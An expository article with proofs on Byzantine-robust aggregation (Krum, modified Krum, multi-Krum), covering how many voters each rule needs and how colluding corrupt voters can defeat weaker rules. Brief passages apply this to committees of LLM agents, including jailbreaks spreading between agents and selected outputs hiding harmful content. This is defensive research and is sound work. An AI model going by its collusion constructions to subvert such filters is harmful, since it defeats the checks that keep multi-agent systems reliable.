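# Choosing an output when some voters are corrupt: Krum, related rules and the committee sizes they need

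## Selecting an output when some voters may be corrupt

Byzantine-robust aggregation is the problem of turning several submitted outputs into one result when some of the submitters may be faulty or malicious and nobody knows which. It took its modern form in distributed machine learning, where many machines each compute a correction to a shared model and a central server combines the corrections. The same problem arises when several sensors or language models answer one question and a program must choose one answer. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known rule, Krum, which selects the output whose nearest neighbours lie closest to it.

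A voter is a participant that submits an output, called a "worker" or "client" in the training literature. The committee size n is the number of voters whose outputs the rule compares. A Byzantine voter may submit anything, and the fault bound f is the largest number of Byzantine voters that the rule is set to tolerate. The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

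### The fault model

In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, a trusted collector (their "parameter server") receives one output from each of the n voters, applies the rule and acts on the result. If a voter sends nothing, the collector uses a vector of zeros instead. Byzantine voters know the rule and what the honest voters have submitted, and they can coordinate what they send. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, because a guarantee that holds against such voters also holds against less capable ones.

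Byzantine behaviour need not involve an attacker. The conference version of the same paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs, network asynchrony and biases in local datasets as causes alongside deliberate attack. The distinction between malice and error matters even less to the rule when the voters are language models. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses "Byzantine" for both adversarial agents, which depart from the protocol at will, and faulty agents, which follow it but give unreliable answers. That paper also drops the trusted collector, which Krum and its relatives keep in the form considered here. Its agents exchange answers with their neighbours over a network, and each one filters what it receives.

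The collector also needs a distance between outputs. For numbers, this is the absolute difference. For vectors, it is usually the Euclidean distance, written ‖x − y‖. For texts, an embedding model first produces vectors, with texts of similar meaning near each other. Other distances apply to the outputs directly, such as the number of edits needed to turn one string into another.

These rules depend heavily on two assumptions, one of which is that somebody can specify f in advance. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) objects that the share of compromised agents in a running system can change, for instance when a jailbreak spreads from agent to agent. The objection is sound and applies to every rule with a fixed f, because a guarantee for two Byzantine voters does not cover three. The survey also objects that classical fault tolerance expects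 deterministic, verifiable behaviour, while language models give different outputs from run to run. This is a serious problem for protocols that check whether replicas match exactly, but a much smaller one for Krum, because Blanchard and colleagues model the honest outputs as random.

The other assumption is that honest outputs cluster. Blanchard and colleagues assume they are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the right answer. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, point out that this seldom holds when machines train on different data, and that a Byzantine machine is then hard to tell from an honest outlier. The problem may be worse in committees of specialists. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) notes that an honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw information the others did not. A rule that uses only the distances between outputs cannot tell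 that specialist from a corrupt voter.

### Selection rules and blending rules

A selection rule always returns one of the submitted outputs. A blending rule computes a new output from several submissions, for example by taking their mean or their coordinate-wise median, which is the median of each vector component separately. Krum as published is a selection rule. Multi-Krum selects the m outputs with the best Krum scores and then averages them, so it is a blending rule.

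Choosing between selecting one proposal and combining several affects accuracy when the proposals are numbers or gradients, but combining texts or programs may not produce a usable result at all. The average of two texts' embedding vectors generally doesn't correspond to any text, and half of one program joined to half of another will probably not run. Only a selection rule can return a finished text or program exactly as someone wrote it, with its citations, tests and internal consistency intact.

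Discrete objects can sometimes be blended sensibly. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang, 2025) studies the generalized median, the object in the whole space that minimizes the sum of distances to the submissions. In one example, four rankings of five items each differ from the order 1-2-3-4-5 by a single swap of neighbours. The generalized median is 1-2-3-4-5, at a total distance of 4, although no voter submitted it. The medoid is the minimizer among the submissions alone, and here every submission ties at a total distance of 6.

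To blend language model outputs, another model usually reads the candidates and writes a new answer. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) divides aggregation methods into selection and this kind of fusion, and *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) stresses that its fused output can differ from every input. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) observes that selection is limited to what the N candidates already contain, while *CoT-based Synthesizer* (2025) reports a fusion method that can reach a correct answer even when every candidate is wrong. But the fusing model also reads the Byzantine text, and a distance-based proof doesn't cover what the model then writes.

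*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes an intermediate design in which evaluator agents give every answer a numerical score and the system combines the scores with a geometric median. The geometric median is the point that minimizes the sum of unsquared distances to the submissions.

If the rule picks a Byzantine voter's text, the collector gets all of it, including anything the voter hid in it. The guarantees below limit how far the chosen output is from the honest ones, but they don't ensure that an honest voter wrote it. Two programs can be very close in embedding space even though only one of them deletes files.

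### Why a weighted average fails against one Byzantine voter

The obvious blend is the mean, perhaps with more weight on voters with a good record. Blanchard and colleagues show in one line that no such scheme survives a single Byzantine voter. Let the rule be

$$F(V_1,\ldots,V_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i V_i$$

where V_i is the output of voter i and λ_i is its fixed, non-zero weight. Suppose that voter n is Byzantine and wants the result to be some vector U. It submits

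$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i .$$

The first term contributes exactly U, and the second cancels everything the other voters sent, so F = U. With five honest values of 9.8, 10.0, 10.15, 10.3 and 10.6 and a plain mean over six voters, a Byzantine voter can make the output 1,000 by submitting 5,949.15. If its weight were smaller, the voter could send a larger number. A weight of zero would stop the attack, but the collector would have to know which voter was corrupt.

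The proof only works if the weights do not depend on the submitted outputs. *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) constructs a weighted average, the Soft Medoid, whose weights shrink rapidly for outputs far from the rest, and proves that no minority can move it arbitrarily far. So the mean is vulnerable more because its weights ignore where the outputs lie than because it averages them.

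### Why the closest-to-all rule fails against two

A natural repair is to select the submitted output with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. This works tolerably against one Byzantine voter. The sum grows with distance from the mean of all submissions, so the rule selects the submission nearest that mean. If a Byzantine voter submits 60 alongside the five honest values, the mean moves to 18.475, but 60 is still far from it, and the rule selects the honest value 10.6.

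A second Byzantine voter can submit 18.475, the mean of the other six values. The mean of all seven is then still 18.475, and no other submission can have a smaller sum.

| Submitted value | Voter | Sum of squared distances | Sum of plain distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | honest | 2,596.3 | 60.7 |
| 10.0 | honest | 2,572.3 | 59.7 |
| 10.15 | honest | 2,554.7 | 59.3 |
| 10.3 | honest | 2,537.4 | **59.1** |
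| 10.6 | honest | 2,503.7 | 59.4 |
| 18.475 | Byzantine | **2,069.6** | 83.1 |
| 60 | Byzantine | 14,139.8 | 290.7 |

The voter at 60 cannot win. It only pulls the mean towards its partner's value, and it can do so by any distance. If it submits 600, the partner wins with 108.475; if it submits 6,000, the partner wins with 1,008.475. Blanchard and colleagues give the general construction for any f of two or more, in which all but one of the Byzantine voters submit values far away and the remaining one submits the resulting mean.

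The last column of the table suggests that squaring the distances causes the problem, since with plain distances the winner is 10.3, the median. If a Byzantine output is at distance d from an honest one, it is farther than the honest one from each of the n − f honest outputs by about d (exactly d if the honest outputs coincide), and nearer to each of the f Byzantine outputs by at most d. Its sum of plain distances is therefore larger by roughly (n − 2f)d, and for large d it loses whenever honest voters are in the majority. With squared distances, another Byzantine output at a great distance M can lower its sum by about 2Md relative to the honest output's, and this reduction has no limit because M has none. In the table, the output at 60 adds 2,440 to the score of 10.6 but only 1,724 to the score of 18.475. That difference of 716 outweighs the 345 that the five honest outputs add to the score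 of 18.475.

The introduction to the 2017 paper loosely describes the failing rule as minimizing the sum of distances, but its argument uses squared distances. Geisler and colleagues show that the medoid with plain distances, a special case of their result, withstands any corrupt minority. Nienkötter and colleagues find the same difference between plain and squared distances for the generalized median. It withstands any corrupt minority under every metric (a distance that obeys the triangle inequality), but under a weak assumption it loses this robustness when the metric is squared or raised to a higher whole power. Krum keeps the squared distances and instead repairs the rule by leaving the most distant outputs out of each score.

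### Three meanings of "tolerates f faults"

In papers on these rules, the claim that a rule tolerates f faults, or needs a certain number of voters to do so, has at least three different meanings.

Blanchard and colleagues framed their guarantee, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, for gradient descent, the training method that moves a model's parameters step by step down the slope of its error. The honest voters submit independent random vectors with mean g, the true gradient. The f Byzantine voters submit any vectors, which may depend on the honest ones. For an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, the rule F must satisfy

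$$\langle \mathbb{E}F,\,g\rangle\;\ge\;(1-\sin\alpha)\,\|g\|^2\;>\;0 .$$

Here 𝔼F is the expected result, ‖g‖ is the length of g, and the angle brackets denote the scalar product, which is positive when two vectors point broadly the same way. If the expected result lies within a distance r of g, with r smaller than ‖g‖, then its direction differs from that of g by at most α, where sin α = r/‖g‖, and the inequality follows. A further condition keeps the steps from becoming too long by bounding the average second, third and fourth powers of the result's length in terms of the same quantities for honest outputs.

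This guarantee concerns the direction of the output, averaged over many possible rounds. Direction is what matters for a gradient, and the zero vector means no change. A committee that estimates a temperature has no such natural zero. On the number line with g = 10, an expected result of 1,000 easily satisfies the inequality. Only the condition on the powers could rule it out, and the definition leaves that condition's constants unspecified.

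Bounded error is the older notion, from robust statistics. Geisler and colleagues define it through the breakdown point, which is the smallest fraction of outputs that an adversary must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. For seven voters, the mean has a breakdown point of 1/7 and the medoid one of 4/7. This definition requires neither probabilities nor a true answer, and it extends to strings and rankings. But it is weak, since even a rule that always returns zero, whatever the votes, has bounded error. Nienkötter and colleagues also remark that a distance with an upper limit has no breakdown point, because nothing can move arbitrarily far. Many embedding models scale their vectors to length one, which puts any two texts at most 2 apart, so every selection rule has bounded error, even one that always selects a corrupt voter's output.

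The robustness coefficient κ* measures the error against the honest voters' own disagreement. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define it as

$$\kappa^{*}(F)=\sup_{\substack{x_1,\ldots,x_n\in\mathbb{R}^d\\ S\subseteq\{1,\ldots,n\},\ |S|=n-f}}\frac{\|F(x_1,\ldots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2}{v_S}.$$

The x_i are the n submitted vectors, each with d components. S is a set of n − f voters who might be the honest ones, and x̄_S is the mean of their outputs. The numerator is the squared distance from the rule's result to x̄_S. The denominator, v_S, is the variance of the outputs in S, which is their average squared distance from x̄_S. The supremum, "sup", takes the worst case over all submissions and all choices of S, because the collector doesn't know which voters are honest. A convention removes the 0/0 case, which occurs when all outputs in S coincide and the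 rule returns their common value. Bareilles and colleagues call a rule f-robust when κ* is finite.

For the seven values above, let S be the five honest voters. Their values have mean 10.17 and variance 0.0736. The closest-to-all rule returns 18.475, which makes the fraction about 937. Replacing 60 with 600 raises it above 131,000, and it grows without limit as that value increases, so κ* is infinite for this rule at f = 2. The median, 10.3, gives a fraction of 0.23. The formula also covers the case where 9.8 and 10.0 are the Byzantine values and the other five, including 60, are honest. The median then misses their mean by 11.6, but the fraction is only 0.36 because those five values are so spread out.

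A finite κ* is the most informative of these guarantees for a committee that meets once, since it holds for every set of submissions and gives a numerical bound. It is also informative for unit-length embeddings, because the result must be near the honest voters when they nearly agree. The older definition by Allouah and colleagues, (f, κ)-robustness, requires only that some constant κ bound the same fraction. A published κ may therefore be far larger than κ*, which is by definition the smallest constant that works. Both guarantees require an honest majority, n > 2f.

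The committee size Krum needs depends on the definition of robustness and the version of the rule. For two faults (f = 2), the literature contains valid proofs that start from five, seven and nine voters. Blanchard and colleagues prove (α, f)-Byzantine resilience for Krum as published with seven or more voters, provided that the honest outputs are accurate enough, and they leave open whether fewer would suffice. Allouah and colleagues prove (f, κ)-robustness with five or more voters for a modified Krum that counts one more neighbour in each score. They report that an earlier analysis, under a related definition, required n > 4f, or at least nine voters.

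## Proofs for Krum and its minimum of 2f + 3 voters

Blanchard and colleagues considered fixing the closest-to-all rule by examining every subset of n − f outputs and keeping the one whose members lie closest together. They rejected this because the number of subsets can grow exponentially with the size of the committee. Their alternative, Krum, takes less computation because it only leaves the most distant outputs out of each score.

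### How published Krum selects an output

The 2017 version of the rule, published Krum, works as follows for n voters and a fault bound f.

1. Compute the squared distance between every two outputs.
2. For each output, find the n − f − 2 other outputs nearest to it. These are its neighbours.
3. Add up the squared distances from the output to its neighbours. The sum is the output's score.
4. Return the output with the lowest score. If several outputs tie, return the one whose voter has the smallest identifier.

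In symbols, with i → j meaning that V_j is a neighbour of V_i, the score is

$$s(i)=\sum_{i\to j}\|V_i-V_j\|^2 .$$

For the seven values that defeated the closest-to-all rule, with f = 2, each output has 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours.

| Submitted value | Voter | Three nearest other values | Krum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | honest | 10.0, 10.15, 10.3 | 0.4125 |
| 10.0 | honest | 10.15, 9.8, 10.3 | **0.1525** |
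| 10.15 | honest | 10.0, 10.3, 9.8 | 0.1675 |
| 10.3 | honest | 10.15, 10.0, 10.6 | 0.2025 |
| 10.6 | honest | 10.3, 10.15, 10.0 | 0.6525 |
| 18.475 | Byzantine | 10.6, 10.3, 10.15 | 198.15 |
| 60 | Byzantine | 18.475, 10.6, 10.3 | 6,634.78 |

The winner is 10.0, with a score of 0.15² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.1525. The value 60 is not counted as a neighbour of any other value, so moving it to 600 or 6,000 changes no other score, and the earlier attack has no effect.

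Krum can still select a Byzantine output. If both Byzantine voters submit 10.6, three outputs have that value, and each scores 0 + 0 + 0.3² = 0.09, which is lower than the score for 10.0. Krum breaks the tie between the three by voter identifier. The collusion moves the result from 10.0 to 10.6, which is still within the range of the honest values. The proofs below establish a similar limit on how far collusion can move the result.

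Krum requires modest computation. For each output, the collector computes n distances over d components and sorts them, which takes time of order nd + n log n. For all n outputs, the time is O(n²(d + log n)). Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues give O(n²·d) in *Brief Announcement*, a short version of the same work. The two bounds are equivalent when d is at least about log n, as it is for any realistic gradient or embedding. Seven voters with embeddings of 1,000 components require 21 distances and about 21,000 squared differences, which is trivial next to generating the texts. Multidimensional approximate agreement, an older technique for agreeing on vectors, takes time of order n^d, which is impractical beyond a few dimensions.

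### How the 2017 proof works

Blanchard and colleagues prove that published Krum has (α, f)-Byzantine resilience if n ≥ 2f + 3 and the honest outputs are accurate enough. An honest output's expected squared distance from the true gradient g is dσ², where σ is the noise per component, so its typical distance from g is √d·σ. They aim to show that Krum's expected result lies within some fixed multiple of √d·σ of g.

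This is fairly easy if an honest output wins, because honest outputs are already near g. The harder case is a Byzantine winner, B, which its voter may have constructed after seeing all the honest outputs. We know nothing about B's distribution, but its score must be at least as low as every other output's.

For any honest output V_i, s(B) ≤ s(i) because B won. The score s(B) is the sum of the squared distances from B to its neighbours, some of which may be Byzantine. Dropping the Byzantine terms cannot increase this sum, so the squared distances from B to its honest neighbours add up to at most s(i).

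This inequality is useful only if B has honest neighbours. It has n − f − 2 neighbours in all, and at most f of them are Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. Dividing by that number gives

$$\text{average squared distance from } B \text{ to its honest neighbours}\;\le\;\frac{s(i)}{n-2f-2}.$$

The minimum committee size comes from the denominator, which becomes positive at n = 2f + 3. With n = 2f + 2, the denominator is zero and the inequality gives no limit.

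The last step is to bound s(i), which may include distances to Byzantine outputs. Of the n − 1 outputs other than V_i, exactly f + 1 are not its neighbours. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far from V_i as every neighbour. The distance from V_i to each Byzantine neighbour can therefore be replaced in the bound by the distance to some honest output. The bound then contains only distances between two honest outputs, and the expected square of such a distance is 2dσ².

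Blanchard and colleagues do not know which honest output is the distant one, so they replace its squared distance by the sum over all n − f − 1 candidates. With up to f Byzantine neighbours to cover, they obtain

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|B-\text{mean of its honest neighbours}\Big\|^2\;\le\;\frac{(n-f-2)+f(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\cdot 2d\sigma^2 .$$

They then add one such term for each of the f voters who might be a Byzantine winner, and 2dσ² for each of the n − f voters who might be an honest winner. The definition of resilience also restricts the powers of the result's length. This bound follows from the same inequalities, because the length of B is at most a constant times the total length of the honest outputs.

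This argument has a gap in the step from the winner's honest neighbours to g. The proof uses g as the expectation of those neighbours' average because every honest output has expectation g. But which outputs are neighbours depends on where they fall. If the Byzantine voters always crowd around the largest honest value, for instance, the winner's honest neighbours will tend to be the large ones, and their average will be too high. The theorem is still correct, and the later analysis of modified Krum can be used to prove it with a better constant.

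### How accurate the honest outputs must be

The total of these terms is η²dσ², where

$$\eta(n,f)^2\;=\;2(n-f)\;+\;2f\cdot\frac{(n-f-2)+f(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2} .$$

The expected result is then within η·√d·σ of g. The angle in the guarantee satisfies sin α = η·√d·σ/‖g‖, and α must be less than 90 degrees, so the noise condition is

$$\eta(n,f)\cdot\sqrt d\,\sigma\;<\;\|g\| .$$

For the smallest committees that the theorem covers, the condition is strict.

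| Voters (n) | Fault bound (f) | η | Honest noise √d·σ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4.24 | 24% of ‖g‖ |
| 7 | 2 | 7.35 | 14% of ‖g‖ |
| 9 | 3 | 11.2 | 9% of ‖g‖ |

With five voters and one fault, the noise in the honest voters' gradients must be under about 24% of the signal, which ensures only that the expected result has some positive component along g. To keep the angle between the expected result and g below 30 degrees, the noise must be under 12%. These percentages refer to noise across the whole vector, which is √d times the noise in each component. For a gradient with a million components, √d = 1,000, so noise that is tiny in each component can easily exceed the limit in total.

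In training, the honest voters can reduce their noise by averaging over more examples, since a batch of k examples divides σ by √k. If the noise from a single example is as large as the gradient, each honest voter needs more than η² examples per step. That means more than 18 examples with five voters, 54 with seven and 126 with nine.

Adding honest voters also eventually weakens the guarantee. With one fault, η is 4.24 for five voters, 4.24 for seven and 4.80 for ten. This happens because the formula adds a term for every possible winner, although only one voter can win. Blanchard and colleagues give the growth of η as O(√n) for a fixed f and O(n) when f grows in proportion to n. The second rate is too low at the minimum committee size, n = 2f + 3, where η² = 2(f³ + 3f² + 2f + 3) and η therefore grows roughly like f^1.5. The linear rate holds only if f stays below a fixed fraction of the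 committee that is smaller than one half.

A more serious difficulty is that the gradient shrinks as training approaches a flat region, while the noise usually doesn't. The convergence theorem in the 2017 paper assumes that the noise condition holds, with the same α, at every point the model's parameters may reach. This assumption requires the noise to vanish wherever the gradient does. Blanchard and colleagues interpret the result more cautiously. They say that training reaches a region where ‖g‖ is at most η·√d·σ, and that inside it the Byzantine voters can exploit the noise to bias the choice.

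Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, examine a case in which the noise does not vanish, because honest voters add random noise of a fixed size to each gradient to protect the privacy of their data. They prove that no aggregation rule can meet a noise condition of this form everywhere, since near a flat point the true gradient becomes smaller than any fixed noise. They also point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so when it is violated the proof of resilience no longer applies, but Krum may still be resilient.

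For an estimate with no natural zero, such as a temperature, the condition has little to do with how Krum behaves. If the true value is 10 and the honest noise is 0.3, the noise is 3% of the signal, below the 14% limit for seven voters. Subtracting 9 from every estimate raises that ratio to 30%, which is over the limit, but Krum still selects the same voter because the distances between estimates haven't changed.

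### Whether 2f + 3 is the true minimum

Blanchard and colleagues left open whether fewer than 2f + 3 voters would suffice. A short derivation, not in their paper, shows that Krum as published still keeps the error bounded with 2f + 2 voters but not with 2f + 1.

The derivation only requires counting neighbours. Let q be the number of neighbours used in each score, b the actual number of Byzantine voters, and D the largest distance between two honest outputs.

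If q ≤ n − b − 1, every honest output has at least q other honest outputs within distance D. Its q nearest outputs are therefore within D, even if corrupt voters submitted some of them, so its score is at most qD².

If q ≥ b, a Byzantine output cannot fill its list of neighbours with accomplices, because only b − 1 of them exist. At least q − b + 1 of its neighbours are honest. Should it win, its score is also at most qD², so the closest of these honest neighbours lies within a distance of

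$$D\sqrt{\frac{q}{q-b+1}} .$$

The Byzantine voters have no influence on D, which depends on the honest outputs alone. Krum therefore has bounded error whenever

$$b\;\le\;q\;\le\;n-b-1 .$$

Published Krum has q = n − f − 2. Against b = f Byzantine voters, the right-hand inequality always holds and the left-hand one becomes n ≥ 2f + 2. With 2f + 2 voters, a Byzantine winner lies within √f·D of some honest output. The 2017 proof requires one more voter because it allows a Byzantine output to have f Byzantine neighbours. An output is never its own neighbour, so a Byzantine output can have at most f − 1 Byzantine neighbours.

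With 2f + 1 voters, each output has only f − 1 neighbours. The f Byzantine voters can all submit the same vector, arbitrarily far from the honest outputs. Each copy's neighbours are then the other f − 1 copies, so it scores zero. If f is at least 2 and the honest outputs all differ, every honest score is positive, so a Byzantine output wins. If f = 1, the three outputs have no neighbours, so every score is zero and the rule returns the output of the voter with the smallest identifier, who may be Byzantine.

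For example, suppose three honest voters submit 10.0, 10.15 and 10.3, and two Byzantine voters both submit 1,000. With f = 2, each output has one neighbour. The lowest honest score is 0.0225, but the copies at 1,000 score zero, so published Krum returns 1,000. Adding a fourth honest voter at 10.6 raises the number of neighbours to two. The score of each copy at 1,000 then includes its squared distance to 10.6 and rises to about 979,000. Krum now returns 10.15, which has the lowest score, 0.045.

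### Modified Krum and committees of 2f + 1

A small change to the rule lowers the minimum by one more voter. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) leaves the f farthest outputs out of each score instead of the f + 1 farthest. Each output then has n − f − 1 neighbours, one more than before. This modified Krum, written Krum*, tolerates any f below n/2, whereas the original required f < (n − 2)/2. The count of neighbours gives the same threshold. With q = n − f − 1 and b = f, the condition b ≤ q becomes n ≥ 2f + 1, and the other inequality holds with equality. In the five-voter example, the modified rule gives each output two neighbours and returns 10.15 instead of 1,000.

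The 2017 proof left f + 1 outputs out of each output's list of neighbours so that at least one omitted output was honest. The distance to that honest output then bounded the distance to any Byzantine neighbour. Leaving out f outputs would have been enough. If an honest output has a Byzantine neighbour, at most f − 1 Byzantine outputs remain outside its list, so at least one of the f omitted outputs must be honest. If it has no Byzantine neighbour, no such bound is needed.

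On the seven values, modified Krum with f = 2 uses four neighbours and selects 10.15, with a score of 0.37. The previously selected value, 10.0, now scores 0.5125 because its neighbours include the more distant 10.6. Each honest value's four neighbours here happen to be the other four honest values, so the rule selects the honest value nearest to the honest mean of 10.17.

Farhadkhani and colleagues bound the error in terms of the honest outputs' diameter, which is the distance D used above. They prove that the result of modified Krum lies within

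$$\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}\right)D$$

of the honest mean. Their argument resembles the count of neighbours. A Byzantine winner must be near at least one honest output, which gives the square root, and that output is within D of every other honest output, which gives the 1. For seven voters and two faults the factor is 2.29.

Allouah and colleagues replace the diameter by the variance of the honest outputs, v_S, and so obtain a bound on the robustness coefficient. They prove that modified Krum satisfies (f, κ)-robustness for every n ≥ 2f + 1 with

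$$\kappa=\frac{6(n-f)}{n-2f} .$$

Let S be the set of n − f honest voters, x̄_S the mean of their outputs, and x* the winning output. Allouah and colleagues count each output as one of its own nearest outputs. This adds a distance of zero, so the scores stay the same, but every list of nearest outputs now has n − f members.

The winning score is at most the average score of the honest outputs. The score of an honest output is at most the sum of its squared distances to all members of S, because its list contains the n − f nearest outputs and S also has n − f members. Averaged over the honest voters, this sum equals 2(n − f)v_S.

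Next they compare the winner's list with S. Both contain n − f of the n outputs, so they have at least n − 2f outputs in common. For each output x_i in both sets,

$$\|x^*-\bar x_S\|^2\;\le\;2\|x^*-x_i\|^2+2\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2 .$$

Now add this inequality over the common outputs. The first terms on the right come to at most twice the winning score, or 4(n − f)v_S. The second terms come to at most 2(n − f)v_S. Therefore

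$$(n-2f)\,\|x^*-\bar x_S\|^2\;\le\;6(n-f)\,v_S ,$$

and dividing by n − 2f gives the stated κ.

This argument doesn't use probabilities, a true gradient or a noise condition, and it doesn't assume that honest voters draw their outputs from the same distribution. It therefore applies to a committee of specialists who disagree, although the error bound grows with their disagreement. For seven voters and two faults, κ is 10. The five honest values in the example have variance 0.0736, so modified Krum returns a value within √(10 × 0.0736) ≈ 0.86 of their mean, whatever the two Byzantine voters output. In the attack considered here, the actual error is 0.02.

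At the minimum size of 2f + 1, κ equals 6(f + 1), which is 12 for three voters, 18 for five and 24 for seven. The guarantee holds at these sizes but is weak. With five voters, it allows an error of about 4.2 times the standard deviation of the honest outputs. The bound is this large partly because the inequalities in the proof are loose. In 2026, Bareilles and colleagues directly bounded κ*, the best possible constant.

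But a large committee cannot bring Krum's coefficient κ close to zero. Allouah and colleagues construct a case in which half the honest voters submit −1, the other half submit 1, and the Byzantine voters also submit 1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1, but Krum returns 1, so κ is at least 1. When the number of honest voters is odd, the same construction still shows that κ is at least 1/3. With an even split, the bound of 1 applies to any rule that must return a submitted value, because it can only return −1 or 1.

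Allouah and colleagues use κ to prove a training guarantee that doesn't require the noise condition. Suppose the honest voters compute exact gradients on their own datasets, and the average squared distance of these gradients from their mean never exceeds G². After enough steps, the method returns a model at which the squared length of the honest mean gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term inversely proportional to the number of steps. If all honest voters hold equivalent data, G is zero and this bound approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

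Real training uses noisy gradients. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that earlier proofs, including the one for Krum, assume this noise vanishes with the gradient, which is often false in practice. In their scheme, each honest voter submits a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum. These averages get closer together as training proceeds, which reduces the diameter D and therefore the influence of the Byzantine voters. The resulting convergence theorem requires only that the loss is smooth and the gradients are unbiased with bounded variance.

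### A smaller noise factor for published Krum

The argument of Allouah and colleagues also repairs the 2017 proof. The result for published Krum is again derived from that argument, and neither paper states it as a theorem.

Published Krum has one neighbour fewer, so each list contains n − f − 1 outputs when it includes the output itself. The winner's list then shares at least n − 2f − 1 outputs with S. The rest of the argument is unchanged, and against f faults it gives

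$$\|x^*-\bar x_S\|^2\;\le\;\frac{6(n-f)}{n-2f-1}\,v_S .$$

Now let the honest outputs be random again, with mean g. The expectation of x̄_S is exactly g, because x̄_S averages all the honest outputs and not a selection that depends on their values. This closes the gap in the original proof. The expected value of v_S is dσ²·(n − f − 1)/(n − f), so the expected result of published Krum lies within η′·√d·σ of g, where

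$$\eta'(n,f)=\sqrt{\frac{6(n-f-1)}{n-2f-1}} .$$

| Voters (n) | Fault bound (f) | η in the 2017 proof | η′ | Noise limit with η′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4.24 | 3.00 | 33% of ‖g‖ |
| 7 | 2 | 7.35 | 3.46 | 29% of ‖g‖ |
| 9 | 3 | 11.2 | 3.87 | 26% of ‖g‖ |

The new factor is smaller than the old one for every committee that the 2017 theorem covers, so the theorem still holds as stated. Blanchard and colleagues also left open whether a factor that grows in proportion to n can be reduced. It can, because η′ stays below a constant when the fraction of Byzantine voters is fixed below one half. With f fixed, η′ falls towards √6 ≈ 2.45 as honest voters join, instead of rising.

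At n = 2f + 2, the formula for η′ is also finite, and the condition on the powers of the result's length holds because the result's distance from x̄_S is at most a constant times the honest standard deviation. Published Krum therefore has (α, f)-Byzantine resilience with 2f + 2 voters if η′·√d·σ is below ‖g‖. With 2f + 1 voters, identical Byzantine outputs can point opposite to g and win, so the threshold is 2f + 2, the same as for bounded error.

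### Published Krum set to f is modified Krum set to f + 1

Published Krum with fault bound f uses n − f − 2 neighbours. Modified Krum with fault bound f + 1 uses n − (f + 1) − 1 neighbours, which is the same number. On the same submissions, the two versions therefore compute identical scores and select the same output, unless they break ties differently.

Every guarantee for modified Krum therefore carries over, with f + 1 in place of f. If n ≥ 2f + 3, published Krum set to f satisfies the robustness bound against f + 1 Byzantine voters, with

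$$\kappa=\frac{6(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2} .$$

For example, suppose that Krum is set to f = 2 with seven voters, three of whom are Byzantine and submit 1,000, while the four honest voters submit 9.8, 10.0, 10.15 and 10.3. Krum scores each output by its distances to its three nearest neighbours. Each output at 1,000 has only two identical copies, so its score must include the distance to an honest value, and Krum does not select it. The formula gives κ = 24, which is a weak but finite guarantee.

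Published Krum can thus survive f faults in a committee smaller than 2f + 3. The size 2f + 3 is the smallest at which it survives f + 1 faults, because 2f + 3 = 2(f + 1) + 1 is the smallest size at which f + 1 Byzantine voters are a minority. The 2017 noise condition was calculated for f faults, so it does not cover the extra one.

Because of this equivalence, a user can run modified Krum on a program that implements only the published rule by entering one fault fewer than the number to be tolerated. For five voters and two faults, the user enters f = 1, which gives each output two neighbours and satisfies n ≥ 2f + 3, a condition the program may enforce. A program that enforces it would reject f = 2. Without that check, f = 2 would give each output only one neighbour and let two identical Byzantine outputs win.

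The naming can also mislead readers comparing results across papers. Farhadkhani and colleagues mark the modified rule with an asterisk, but Allouah and colleagues call it simply Krum and note the change in their appendix. Two experiments labelled "Krum with f = 2" may therefore have used different numbers of neighbours. For seven voters and two faults, the argument above gives κ = 15 for the published rule and κ = 10 for the modified one. Both are upper limits, so they do not show that the modified rule is more accurate on any particular set of outputs.

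## Proofs for multi-Krum and the number of outputs it may average

Krum returns one output and discards the rest, including most of the honest voters' work. The mean of m independent honest outputs has 1/m of the variance of a single one, so a larger m is better when outputs can be averaged. If f of the n voters are Byzantine, m cannot safely exceed n − f, because a larger average includes at least one Byzantine output whatever the scores are, and its voter can move the result arbitrarily far. The proofs for multi-Krum differ in how close to n − f they allow m to be and in what they guarantee for the values of m they allow.

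### Two procedures with one name

Blanchard and colleagues described two ways of choosing the m outputs. In the iterated version, which they called m-Krum, the collector runs Krum, removes the winner, and runs Krum again on the remaining outputs until it has m winners. In the one-pass version, it computes the scores once and takes the m outputs with the lowest scores. "Multi-Krum" now usually means the one-pass version.

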